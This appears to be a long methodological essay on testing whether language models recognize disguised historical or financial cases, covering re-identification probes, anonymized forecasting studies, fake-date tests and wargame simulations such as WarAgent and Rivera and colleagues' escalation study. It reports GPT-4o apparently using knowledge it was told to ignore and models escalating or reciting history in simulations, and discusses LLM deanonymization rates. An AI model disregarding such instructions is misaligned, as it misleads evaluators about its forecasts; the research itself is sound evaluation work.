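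A disguised scenario resembles the Mozart question in that it describes something without naming it. One way to check whether the model recognizes the real case is the logit lens, a method described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A model normally converts its internal state into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies this conversion to earlier layers, so a researcher can see which words are most probable partway through. As the model processes the text about Blue and Red, the researcher could check whether "Cuba" or "Khrushchev" becomes unusually probable.

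The experiments described in the summary of *Before the Word* used factual questions, and no published study seems to have run similar experiments on a disguised historical crisis. Such a study would need a comparison text, because any story about missiles on an island might make "Cuba" somewhat more probable. It would also have to show that recognizing the real case affects the model's advice. Researchers could test this by replacing the internal state in which "Cuba" appears with one from an invented crisis and seeing whether the advice changes. This requires access to the model's weights, which most evaluators of commercial models don't have.

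### Designing a re-identification probe

Most evaluators have to ask the model which real case it recognizes, and they should ask in a separate session from the main test. Asking beforehand tells the model that there may be a real case to find, which could change its decision. If they ask afterwards in the same conversation, the model can see its own decision and may pick a historical case that matches it. The separate session should use the same text, model version, tools and amount of reasoning as the main test. The amount of reasoning can change the result. With search available, GPT-5 Mini identified 24.8% of the people in Wen and Li's interviews at its lowest reasoning setting and 38.7% at a high setting.

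The wording of the question matters too. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) prompts the model to consider how different clues might combine to identify a person, which is a good idea here too. But the prompt also includes the instruction "Be conservative and precise", which suits someone who wants a reliable name but not an evaluator who also wants to know about weak suspicions.

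The evaluator should therefore ask the model for several guesses, with a probability for each and for the possibility that the case is invented. Asking for only one guess would miss partial recognition like that in the earlier calculation with missiles and blockades. For each guess, the evaluator should also ask for the date and what happened next, to distinguish recognizing the countries from recalling the episode.

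Evaluators can't assume that a model's probabilities are accurate. In Wen and Li's study, the six strongest setups were right on 18–45% of all their guesses and 89–97% of those they labeled "High" or "Very High" confidence. But the labels meant different things for different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 97% of its "Very High" guesses and only 44% of its "High" ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "Very High" guesses were right 99% of the time with web search and 55% without it.

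To check the probabilities, an evaluator needs cases with known answers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) created some by removing identifying details from online profiles that weren't anonymous. An evaluator can similarly disguise other historical crises, including some very lightly. If the model doesn't report recognizing even the lightly disguised ones, its failure to name the main case is very weak evidence that the disguise worked.

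The probe also needs decoys, which are scenarios in the same style with no real counterpart. Without them, an evaluator can't tell recognition from a habit of naming famous cases. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reduced headlines to a single abstract sentence about their likely effect on the company and asked GPT-4o to guess the industry from five options. GPT-4o was right about 25% of the time, when random guessing would give 20%, though they describe its performance as far above chance. Its accuracy was 62.4% for consumer companies but only 5.9% for health companies, so it may have answered "consumer" too often.

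The numbers in this example are invented. They show the average probabilities that a model might give for four texts.

| Text | Cuban Missile Crisis | Another real crisis | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island crisis, light disguise | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Island crisis, full disguise | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Decoy: invented crisis over missiles on an island | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decoy: invented dispute over a canal | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

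The lightly disguised version shows that the model names the crisis when it recognizes it. With the full disguise, it still gives Cuba a probability of 0.40, but it gives 0.30 to a crisis that never happened. Most of the probability it gives Cuba therefore comes from the general idea of missiles on an island. Removing more details of the real case would probably lower that probability only slightly, so the evaluator would have to change the situation itself.

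The decoy's 0.30 is also a concern, because a model that associates an invented crisis with Cuba may base its answer on how the real crisis ended.

A handful of decoys is too few to measure a model's false-alarm rate. If the model names no real case for any of 20 decoys, its true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The evaluator should also keep some texts and at least one strong model out of the writing of the disguise. Otherwise the final probe will have the same weakness as entity neutering, where the disguise only has to defeat the guesser that helped to write it.

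## Forecasts from anonymized financial text

A re-identification probe shows whether a model recognizes a disguised case, but not whether recognition changes its answer. Forecasts of share prices or credit ratings are well suited to measuring this effect because they have dates and numerical outcomes that can be scored without human judgment. A researcher can give a model the same text with and without the company's name and compare the accuracy of the forecasts. Repeating the comparison on events after the model's cutoff shows how the name affects forecasts when the model can't remember the outcome.

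### When anonymized headlines earned more

This comparison goes back to Glasserman and Lin's *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They asked GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, whether a headline was good or bad for a company's share price in the short term. A simulated portfolio bought the shares after good news, bet against them after bad news and held each position for about a day, ignoring trading costs. In the anonymized version, a program replaced the company's name and main products with "Blahblahblah". Other random strings gave similar results.

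One of the paper's examples is the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad news. A model that has memorized the poor earnings announced the next day might label the headline bad. This is look-ahead bias, and trading on that label would make money in a test on past data. A model that has learned only that Google generally did well in 2019 might label the headline good, which is the distraction effect.

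The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the names had no effect.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Anonymized | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the web, companies of all sizes | Before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| From Thomson Reuters, large companies | Before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
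| From the web, companies of all sizes | After the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| From Thomson Reuters, large companies | After the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

The original headlines should have won before the cutoff, since remembering the next day's return can only help. Instead the anonymized ones earned more in both collections. Glasserman and Lin conclude that GPT-3.5's general knowledge of the companies did more harm than its memory of outcomes did good. (Their text gives the Reuters difference as 4.37 basis points, but that is the difference between the standard deviations. The means differ by 3.10.)

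A headline about Pfizer's $160 billion bid for Allergan, another drug company, shows how this might happen. GPT-3.5 classified the bid as bad for Allergan's shares when the headline included the companies' names, but as good when Allergan's name was hidden. The shares rose 6%. Six months later, the deal collapsed and the shares fell 15%. If GPT-3.5 had memorized the collapse, that information made its short-term forecast worse.

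Names also seem to have made the model take positions too readily. In the Reuters data before the cutoff, GPT-3.5 took a position on the original headline but stayed neutral on the anonymized one in about 10% of cases. It was right in 5.2% of all cases and wrong in 5.0%, so these extra positions were little more accurate than chance. It took a position on only the anonymized headline in 2.6% of cases.

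Glasserman and Lin use "distraction effect" for every way a company's name changes the answer, apart from specific knowledge of what happened next, so the term includes useful background knowledge as well as misleading impressions. The names may therefore carry useful information even though their net effect was harmful for this model and this trading rule. The results after the cutoff are mixed. The anonymized headlines still did better for the large companies, about which GPT-3.5 presumably had the most information, but they did worse in the broader collection, and neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

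### When anonymization removes the signal

Wu and colleagues found the opposite in the credit downgrade test described earlier: risk scores from the original earnings calls predicted downgrades better than scores from either anonymized version. The main sample has 2,488 calls from November 2023 to December 2024, all after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff. When they put the original score and an anonymized score into the same statistical model, only the original score helped to predict downgrades.

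To check whether memory could explain the advantage, they added calls from the year before the cutoff. If GPT-4o-mini had memorized downgrades, its scores should have predicted them better in that year, but they didn't. For the original text, a one-standard-deviation higher score went with an increase in downgrade risk that was 0.5 percentage points smaller before the cutoff than after it, a difference well within chance.

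That check has a weakness because the model was forecasting 12 months ahead. A company that held its call in September 2023 might be downgraded the following summer, long after the cutoff, so the model had nothing to remember. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a three-month horizon and again found no sign that the model remembered the outcomes. Both tests still cover only the last year before the cutoff, and the model may have read little about those downgrades because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. The result makes look-ahead bias an unlikely explanation in this test, but not in tests on older and more famous events.

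Wu and colleagues also restored one kind of detail at a time to find out what the masking had removed. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of a downgrade rose when the model's score increased by one standard deviation.

| Version of the call | Increase |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 |
| Masked except for numbers and dates | 5.8 |
| Masked except for organizations and people | 5.8 |
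| Masked except for products, laws and similar names | 5.1 |
| Masked except for places | 4.9 |
| Fully masked | 4.7 |

Each estimate has a margin of error of about two points, so the exact order is uncertain. But it makes sense that numbers and company names matter more than places to a reader judging whether a firm can pay its debts.

Besides hiding facts, masking changed how GPT-4o-mini read the calls. In a further analysis, the model rated each call on ten factors that the rating agency S&P uses, such as liquidity and competitive position, and quoted a passage to support each rating. After masking, it often quoted a different passage. On competitive position, it chose only 34% of its original quotations again when a program had replaced names and numbers with labels. Even when it quoted the same passage, it often gave a different rating. Wu and colleagues attribute about 40% of the lost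 predictive power to changes in the evidence and about 60% to changes in how the model read the same evidence.

The changed ratings mostly rose. When labels replaced names and numbers, average risk ratings for liquidity, cash flow and two other financial factors increased by three to four percentage points. So masking made the model more pessimistic as well as less accurate. An evaluator who copies this analysis should also run the unmasked text twice, because a model may choose different quotations or ratings for the same text.

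### The anonymization gap

An average loss doesn't show which documents the masking damaged. For that, Wu and colleagues compute an "anonymization gap" for each document:

gap = |A / ρ − R|

R is the model's score for the original text and A its score for the anonymized text. Both are standardized, so they are measured in standard deviations from the average. ρ is the correlation between R and A, about 0.90 in this study.

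Suppose a call scores one standard deviation above average in its original form. If the anonymized version scores 0.9, the gap is |0.9 / 0.9 − 1| = 0, because anonymized scores typically shrink slightly toward the average. If the anonymized version scores 0, the gap is 1, and the masking has made a risky company look average.

Anonymized scores predicted downgrades less well where the gap was larger. When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the link between score and downgrade was about 37% weaker with numbered labels and 24% weaker with entity neutering (the repeated masking and rewriting described earlier).

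Computing the gap requires only the two scores, not outcomes. The gap measures how much the scores disagree, but it can't show which one is better. If memory had inflated the original score, removing that memory would also create a gap.

### Did entity neutering keep the signal?

Entity neutering gave more encouraging results in its developers' tests. From a sample of more than 500,000 news articles, they examined those whose company a model could no longer identify after neutering. Sentiment scores from the original and neutered versions agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted share returns about equally well.

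The two findings conflict less than they seem to. After entity neutering, Wu and colleagues' downgrade scores still had a correlation of 0.907 with the originals, and their link with downgrades kept about four-fifths of its strength (4.9 points, down from 6.1). Both teams therefore found that most of the signal survives. Their tasks also differed, since deciding whether a short article is good or bad news often takes only a phrase or two, whereas judging a firm's credit risk from a long call depends on who the firm is and how large its debts are. The developers' comparison also leaves out articles that the model could still identify, which may have the most distinctive content.

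Researchers disagree about how to interpret the part that disappears. The tests after the cutoff favor Wu and colleagues' view that at least some of it is lost information.

Wu and colleagues also found that original news headlines from after the cutoff predicted returns better than anonymized ones, which seems to conflict with Glasserman and Lin's results. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues removed more of the text. They masked figures and all names, while Glasserman and Lin hid only one company and its products. They also used newer models, which may be better at using information about a company from their training data without it biasing their predictions.

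### Does the forecast depend on recall?

Gao and colleagues leave the names in place and test whether forecasts work better when the model recalls the outcome. They measure recall by giving Llama-3.3-70B only a company and a date and asking whether the share price rose or fell. The recall score is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to "up" and "down", so it is near 0 when the model answers "unknown" and near 1 when almost all the probability goes to "up" or "down".

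Separately, the model reads a headline about the company and predicts good news (+1), neutral (0) or bad news (−1). Gao and colleagues then fit this equation to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023:

next-day return = a × forecast + b × recall + c × (forecast × recall) + adjustments for company and date

The coefficient c measures how much more informative forecasts are on days the model remembers. The estimates were 0.141 for a and 0.162 for c, with a t-statistic of 3.64, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Moving the forecast from neutral to good therefore went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher with no recall and 0.303 points higher with full recall.

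In a second test, the model forecast companies' capital spending from earnings calls. The estimate of c was again positive but much less certain, with a t-statistic of 2.01. Llama's recall score for capital spending was above 0.5 in only about 2% of cases.

After the cutoff, c was no longer statistically significant in either test. This was almost guaranteed, because the recall score for share prices never exceeded 0.0001 in 2024, which left no remembered days to compare with the others. Gao and colleagues see the result as confirmation, but the fall in the recall score is better evidence, because it shows that the score measures exposure in training.

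Memory may not explain all of c before the cutoff either. The days a model has memorized tend to be dramatic, such as the days of Kodak's surge in 2020. On dramatic days, a good headline may go with a larger price rise whether or not the model has memorized the day. Comparing memorized days with equally dramatic days after the cutoff would help separate the two explanations.

The model also had some real skill, however large the memory effect was. In 2024, a good forecast was associated with a return 0.436 percentage points higher than a neutral one, about twice the average difference for the earlier period.

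The test applies to a whole set of forecasts, and it is harder to identify which individual forecasts depend on memory. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *MemGuard-Alpha* with membership inference, which uses the probabilities a model gives to the words of a text to estimate whether the text was in its training data. For a given date, the raw scores seemed to show which of seven small models had training data covering that date. But some models give higher scores overall, and once Roy and colleagues adjusted for that, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Removing the forecasts flagged as memorized didn't improve trading results, and they withdrew an earlier claim that it did.

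### Telling the model not to use what it knows

Telling a model to ignore information after a certain date seems simpler than anonymizing the text, and it keeps every useful detail. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information after 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. They counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 2.5% as the actual figure. The result depended on whether the instruction was in the system message, where developers put standing instructions, or in the user message with the question.

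| Position of the instruction | Correct up to 2010 | Correct after 2010 | Answers after 2010 | Refusals after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 | 1 |
| User message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 | 38 |

The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system message. Lopez-Lira and colleagues contrast the 98.0% with an accuracy of 40% beyond the model's true cutoff. But the 40% comes from a separate test without the 2010 instruction, and their table lists only six quarters for it. An accuracy of 40% would be two right out of five, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Monthly data give better evidence that recall stops at the cutoff. GPT-4o put unemployment on the correct side of 4% in 99% of the months before its cutoff and in 53% of the 17 months after it.

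When the instruction was next to the question, GPT-4o mostly refused to answer about later quarters and was less accurate when it did answer. It may have been trying to comply, but for the reasons given earlier, that doesn't make the remaining answers usable as forecasts from 2010.

They also asked GPT-4o for the daily level of the S&P 500 share index while forbidding it to use any knowledge from after the previous day. Its average error was only 0.81%, but this is weak evidence that it broke the rule, because repeating the previous day's level, which the instruction allowed, would also give a small error. When they supplied the two previous levels for days after its true knowledge cutoff, its average error was 0.64%. GPT-4o was probably still using knowledge of the forbidden day, because it got the direction of the change right 69.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the days after its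 cutoff.

Even a model that fully followed its instructions might fail, because it would need the right publication date for each fact. *Total Recall* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025) tested this with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model recalled unemployment and inflation quite accurately as far back as the Second World War, but missed many of the quarterly swings in economic growth. Its growth figures mixed first-published numbers with later revisions, regardless of which it was asked for. Its publication dates were often right but sometimes off by a few days. These errors add up across many figures, so on a typical day in the past there was a good chance that it would treat at least one major unpublished figure as already public. Changing the prompt to correct dates that were too late produced more dates that were too early.

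Crane and colleagues also tested whether later data had influenced the model's memory of earlier figures. It probably had if the model's figure for a quarter was repeatedly too high when the next quarter's growth turned out much higher than professional forecasters expected. The researchers found suggestive evidence of this pattern even when they told the model to ignore later information. The test assumes that the forecasters made good use of what was known at the time. If they missed something predictable, the model could produce the same pattern without any knowledge of the future.

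### Changing only the date

A fake-date test checks whether a model follows an instruction to ignore knowledge from after a cutoff date, without comparing its forecasts with the outcome. One prompt in *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) states that today is May 15, 2005, and gives the current US interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). It asks the model to forecast the interest rate a year ahead without using any other knowledge from after May 15, 2002. A second prompt gives the same figures and cutoff but states that today is February 15, 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases, so it should give the same range of forecasts.

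Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model, answered the 2005 prompt with 5.0%, the actual rate in May 2006, citing the central bank's behavior in the 1990s. That explanation is reasonable, so we can't tell from this one answer whether the model worked out the rate or remembered it. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one, for each of 80 dates and three economic measures, and compared the two distributions.

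The test had two versions. With the limit set three years before the stated date, a difference suggests look-ahead bias. With the limit set on the stated date, a difference may also come from "context bias". A model's training data contains a lot about the world of May 2005, such as what policymakers were saying, but can't contain the equivalent for 2030. The model's accuracy on past dates could therefore overstate its future accuracy even if it never used later information. None of the three models tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) passed either version. All three were non-reasoning models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

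A model might also fail the test because it associates 2030 with science fiction, or because it takes the stated date as the limit on its knowledge and overlooks the earlier one. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for a general sensitivity to dates by setting the knowledge limit close to the models' release and varying the stated date up to 2035. With some exceptions, forecasts changed much less than they had between real and fake dates. Passing the test wouldn't prove that an instruction works, since later knowledge could affect both forecasts equally.

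Lopez-Lira and colleagues studied both instructions and masking, but on different tasks, so their results don't show which is better at keeping memory out of a forecast. Instructions preserve all the information in the text, including every cue to the model's memory, while masking removes some of those cues along with useful information. Researchers who can't accept either drawback can use events after the model's training cutoff, or models trained only on text from before the events they forecast.

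### Tests without a correct outcome

Glasserman and Lin could tell that company names hurt the model's forecasts because trades based on anonymized headlines earned more. A test of behavior has no comparable measure of success. If a model treats a diplomatic note from the Soviet Union as a threat and the same note from a country called Red as routine, the evaluator knows that the name matters but not which reading is better. A separate question with a right answer can help, such as whether the note sets a deadline. If the note sets no deadline, but the model finds one only when the sender is the Soviet Union, the name has distracted it.

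The anonymization gap can be adapted more directly because it can be measured without knowing outcomes. An evaluator could run many scenarios under both real and invented names, score each version by the share of runs in which the model escalates, and examine the scenarios with the largest gaps. In those scenarios, the invented names changed the model's decision most, either by keeping it from drawing on memory or by hiding information it needed.

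A fake-date test also works for behavior. The evaluator could set the island crisis in October 1962 in one version and October 2040 in another, keep every other stated fact the same, and compare how often the model recommends a blockade. Both versions would have to specify each side's weapons and communications, or the model might reasonably assume that this technology had improved by 2040.

The recall test of Gao and colleagues could be adapted to crises by replacing the share return with the historical decision. An evaluator could measure how well the model recalls each of a large set of real crises from its name and date. If the model's advice matches the historical decision more often in the crises it recalls best, it may be repeating the decision it recalls, and a successful disguise should weaken that pattern. The evaluator would still have to compare crises of similar severity, because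 the best-recalled ones are also likely to be the most dangerous.

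## Historical wars simulated under changed names

A simulated war has no right answer, but its course can be compared with that of the real war. If a model playing a disguised Germany in 1914 makes the same moves as the real Germany, it may have reasoned from the scenario or remembered the war. Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish the two in *War and Peace (WarAgent)*. By their account, WarAgent was the first system to simulate historical events with several language models acting together. It covers both world wars and China's Warring States period. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which are far behind current models.

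In the First World War simulation, a separate copy of the model plays each of eight countries. In every round, each copy can wait, mobilize, declare war, send messages, or propose and accept alliances and treaties. Another copy checks the moves for mistakes, such as accepting an alliance that nobody offered. Each run begins with a triggering event, normally the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

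### A thin disguise

A profile describes each country under six headings: leadership, military capability, resources, historical background, key policy and public morale. Britain's profile lists a population of 46 million, 13.6% of the world economy and a navy larger than the next two combined. France's background includes the loss of Alsace-Lorraine to Germany. The key policy listed for the United States is to "keep safe and keep rich".

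Hua and colleagues worried that a model might recognize the war and replay it, so they changed the names and a few facts.

| Original | Disguised version |
|---|---|
| Britain, France, German Empire, Austria-Hungary, Serbia, Russia, Ottoman Empire | Countries B, F, G, A, S, R and O |
| United States | United States |
| Alsace-Lorraine | Two iron mines |
| Dardanelles Strait | Allison Strait |
| Assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand | Assassination of the king of Country A |

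The new names keep the real initials, and the United States keeps its whole name. The list of changes does not mention the figures in the profiles. The model therefore receives a scenario in which assassins from Country S have killed the king of Country A, Country B is an island with the world's largest navy, and Country F has lost two iron mines to Country G.

Hua and colleagues don't report asking the models which war was being simulated, but GPT-4 could probably have identified it. In the re-identification tests described earlier, it could name most of the subjects of masked Wikipedia biographies, few of whom are as well known as the First World War.

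### How closely the runs followed history

The table shows how well the disguised simulations matched the real events up to early August 1914. Each score is the average of seven runs after six rounds, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | Alliances | Mobilization | War declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.78 | 92.09 | 54.60 |
| Claude 2 | 60.69 | 97.96 | 16.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.28 | 78.06 | 7.83 |

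The alliance score measures how closely the simulated blocs match the historical ones. For mobilization and war declarations, the score is the number of items found in both the simulation and history, divided by the number found in either.

The mobilization scores are less impressive than they look, because every country except the United States has mobilized in the answer key. A simulation in which all eight countries always mobilize would therefore score 7/8, or 87.5. The answer key for war declarations omits Britain's declaration of war on Germany on August 4, 1914, so a run that correctly includes it loses points.

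In all seven GPT-4 runs, Britain allied with France, Germany with Austria-Hungary, and Russia with Serbia. Austria-Hungary always went to war against Serbia and Russia. France fought Germany in five runs, but Britain fought Germany in only one. In another run, Britain and France sided with Germany and Austria-Hungary against Russia and Serbia.

Some moves were also nothing like those made in 1914. In one run, France offered to help Austria-Hungary against both Serbia and Germany, Austria-Hungary's ally, in return for support over Alsace-Lorraine. GPT-4 therefore wasn't reproducing the war move by move, but its choices could still have reflected training data about which countries were on the same side.

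### Two checks for recall

For the first check, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 108 examples describing a world in which Austria-Hungary didn't declare war after the assassination and the First World War never happened. If the simulations relied on memory, at least some of them should now have ended in peace. All seven still ended in a world war, and Hua and colleagues concluded that the simulation may not depend on what the model learned in training.

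GPT-3.5 was a poor choice for this check. It had always produced a world war, often a senseless one in which Britain fought France and Serbia fought the United States. A model that declares war almost at random isn't reproducing the events of 1914, so changing its memory of them should make little difference. GPT-4 would have been a better choice because its wars resembled the real one.

The check has other weaknesses. The training examples used real names, and Hua and colleagues don't report testing whether GPT-3.5 had learned the new history or connected it with Countries A and S. War broke out in all seven runs, but that result is compatible with a true chance of peace as high as about 35%, at the 95% confidence level.

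In the second check, the researchers gave the models the real names and told them to replicate history. By the second round, alliance accuracy was 97.43% for all three models and mobilization accuracy was 100%. Accuracy on war declarations was only 13% to 19%, because the models declared almost every war of 1914–18 at once. The runs were nearly identical across models and random seeds (the starting numbers that make one run differ from the next). No countries signed non-intervention treaties, which were common in the disguised runs.

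Hua and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that anonymization worked, but they changed the names and the instructions together, as GPT-4's alliance scores show.

| | No instruction to replicate history | Told to replicate history |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised names | 77.78 (round 6) | Not run |
| Real names | Not run | 97.43 (round 2) |

GPT-4 was told to replicate history, so its score of 97.43 shows only that it had learned the history. A test with real names and no such instruction would have shown how much the names mattered. If GPT-4 had also scored about 78 on that test, the disguise probably made little difference to the alliances. A test with disguised names and the instruction would have shown whether the disguise worked, because a model can't replicate a history it can't identify.

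The disguised runs varied, which is evidence against complete recitation. Payne makes a similar argument about simulated nuclear crises: the models behaved very differently in the same Cold War setting, so historical cues can't have determined the outcome. But the models may still have partly recognized the historical wars, which could make war more likely in every run even if the runs differed.

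### Profiles written with hindsight

Further experiments with GPT-4 help show what drove the simulations. Hua and colleagues replaced the assassination with other opening events and ran each version three times. A naval incident between Britain and Germany led to war in one run, and a clash between Austria-Hungary and Russia over the Dardanelles did so in two. When the opening event was "Today is sunny, and nothing special happened", there was no war. But in all three of those runs, Britain, France, Russia and Serbia formed one bloc, Germany and Austria-Hungary formed another, and every country had mobilized by the fifth round.

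Hua and colleagues infer that a conflict like the First World War was bound to happen eventually. That inference holds only if GPT-4 derived the blocs from the countries' circumstances, but GPT-4 may have reproduced them from its training data. The prompt also instructed each country to identify potential allies and enemies before choosing a move, which made blocs of some kind likely.

The text of the prompts clearly had some effect. When the prompts included instructions to be cautious, no war broke out in any of three ten-round runs. When Hua and colleagues deleted the history between France and Germany, the two countries no longer fought each other. But tripling France's army and cutting Germany's to a third made no visible difference, even when Germany was no longer described in the profile as having a leading army. This result would be expected if GPT-4 was partly replaying 1914, although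 it may just have given motives more weight than military strength.

Deleting the Franco-German history removed a motive for war, but it also removed a clue to which war was being simulated. Changing the history would have been more informative. For example, the profile could have stated that Country R had taken the iron mines from Country F. If F then allied with G against R, GPT-4 would be following the profile. If F still allied with R against G, GPT-4 would probably be relying on the real history in its training data.

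Hindsight can also enter through the profiles. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models run a simulated company through the history of technology since 1990. The paper describes "briefing-selection leakage", in which every fact in a briefing may be true and predate the decision, but whoever selected the facts knew which ones would matter.

WarAgent's profiles are open to the same objection, because the people who wrote them knew how 1914 turned out. An observer in 1913 might have given Britain's old colonial rivalries with France and Russia as much space as its naval race with Germany. If a profile emphasizes the naval race, even a model with no training data about the First World War could put Britain on the right side. Changing the names would not remove that emphasis. Ghosh suggests using fictional periods, or periods after the model's training cutoff.

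### Named and disguised history in later simulations

Some later simulations use real names and treat a match with history as a sign of success. *From Script to Stage* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis with GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, starting from the request "I want to reproduce the Cuban Missile Crisis". If a run strayed from the storyline, a supervising model introduced a "correction event" to bring it back. The crisis ended peacefully, as would be expected given the request and the corrections.

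GPT-5 mini then compared the simulated decisions with the historical ones and gave them a similarity score of 72.5. When Guo and colleagues forced the simulated Kennedy to take a hard line, the crisis ended in limited fighting, but the score fell only to 66.3. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a simulation got the important decisions right.

*Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) reports 60 runs of a game based on the same crisis, in which 93% of the paths ended in de-escalation. The real crisis also ended that way, but a model that had memorized the outcome would produce the same result.

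Using real names doesn't always make a model reproduce the historical outcome, though. In *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* (2025), language models ran a role-playing game about the murder of the philosopher Moritz Schlick in Vienna in 1936. The player was only supposed to observe and report, but could sometimes prevent the murder.

*SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of named and disguised history. It tested six recent models on forecasting the course of five real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran. Wang and colleagues replaced the names and shifted all the dates within each event by the same amount, up to 180 days. Three models then tried to identify the events, and the researchers reworked or rejected any that were too recognizable.

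The forecasters estimated the probability that various developments would occur within a set number of days. Perfect forecasts would score 100, and answering 50% every time would score 50. Restoring the real names and dates changed the average score by only 1.0 point.

The difference was probably small because the models remembered little that helped with such detailed questions. Their forecasting scores stayed well below 100 even with the real names. The models could also have recognized the events in disguise, but the three that tried to identify the events had failed to name them. The outbreak of a world war is much easier to remember, so the result may not carry over to WarAgent.

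No published study seems to have run the same simulated war with and without its real names while keeping the instructions the same.

### Napoleon always invades Russia

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report a clearer sign of recitation. When language models played a set of Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. League and Dawson compare this to language models' failures on tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 9.

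The date of France's attack on Russia is the most informative detail. France might have good reasons to attack in many versions of the war, but a player weighing the situation would sometimes attack in 1811 or 1813, or not at all.

League and Dawson describe this as "limited testing". They don't name the model, give the number of games or describe the positions France invaded from. They refer to France and Russia by name and mention no disguise, so the model most likely saw the real names. The result doesn't show whether changing the names would have stopped the invasions. The game's goals may also have favored an attack, just as an explicit goal seemed to favor escalation in their separate nuclear games.

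### Departing from history by degrees

League and Dawson propose a study to find when a model stops reciting history. An evaluator would start with a scenario that matches the historical record exactly, then gradually add differences until the model no longer follows the course of the real war. League and Dawson also suggest varying how much information the model gets about the state of the game, because they expect detailed information to encourage new strategies. The study would need several historical scenarios and many games.

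For the invasion of Russia, the steps might be:

1. The situation matches early 1812.
2. Russia has rejoined Napoleon's trade blockade of Britain, which removes one of his main reasons for war.
3. Austria and Prussia, which in reality sent troops to join the invasion, are now allied with Russia.
4. Disease has killed half the French army before the campaign begins.

A model that bases its decision on the situation described should invade less often at each step, while one that repeats the history of 1812 will keep invading until the scenario is no longer recognizable as that war.

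Each step makes an invasion less sensible and the historical case harder to recognize. If the invasions stop at the fourth step, the model may be responding to the state of the French army, or it may no longer recognize the war. Running every step with both real and invented names would help separate these explanations.

| Version | Model that recites | Model that weighs the situation |
|---|---|---|
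| Real names, historical situation | Invades | Probably invades |
| Real names, no good reason to invade | Invades | Doesn't invade |
| Invented names, historical situation | Invades if it recognizes the case | Probably invades |
| Invented names, no good reason to invade | Invades if it recognizes the case | Doesn't invade |

If a model invades for no good reason under real names but not under invented ones, the new names have probably kept it from repeating the history. If it invades under both, either it has recognized the historical war or it tends to attack in any war. Testing it on an invented war with no historical counterpart would show whether it has that tendency.

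Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) applied a similar design to reading comprehension in *MemoReason*. They took passages from 100 Wikipedia articles and replaced a growing share of the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. When all of these were replaced, all nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, by up to 15.7 percentage points on one type of question. But when the models answered a question about an invented passage incorrectly, they rarely gave the answer from the real article.

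Familiarity apparently helped the models reason about the real passages without directly supplying the answers. In a wargame, a model could similarly play a familiar war more skillfully than an invented one, and an evaluator who looks only for historical moves could miss this.

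## Crisis decisions by invented, color-coded and real states

Most crisis simulations don't follow a particular war, so the model has no sequence of historical moves to repeat. The evaluator invents the states, gives real ones new names or keeps the real names, and records how often the model escalates. What the model has learned about real countries can still affect the result. If it identifies a nation called Orange as Russia, it may play Orange the way it expects Russia to behave.

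### Eight nations named after colors

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight nations for 14 simulated days. In each run, a separate copy of the same model controlled each nation. Every day, each copy wrote private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

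Rivera and colleagues call the nations "simplified and anonymized versions of key real-world nations". They changed some details to keep the models from associating the nations with real countries. They don't name the originals, but most are easy to guess.

| Nation | Clues in its description | Likely original |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Regards Pink as a renegade province and has border tensions with Yellow | China |
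| Pink | Few countries officially recognize it, and Blue supports its security | Taiwan |
| Orange | Wants to expand to its historic borders by any means | Russia |
| Blue | Promotes democracy as a global leader and has a special relationship with White | United States |
| Purple | Promotes the prosperity of its member states | European Union |
| White | Recently left Purple and once ruled Yellow | United Kingdom |
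| Yellow | Follows a policy of non-alignment | India |
| Green | Is a leading voice on its continent | Unclear |

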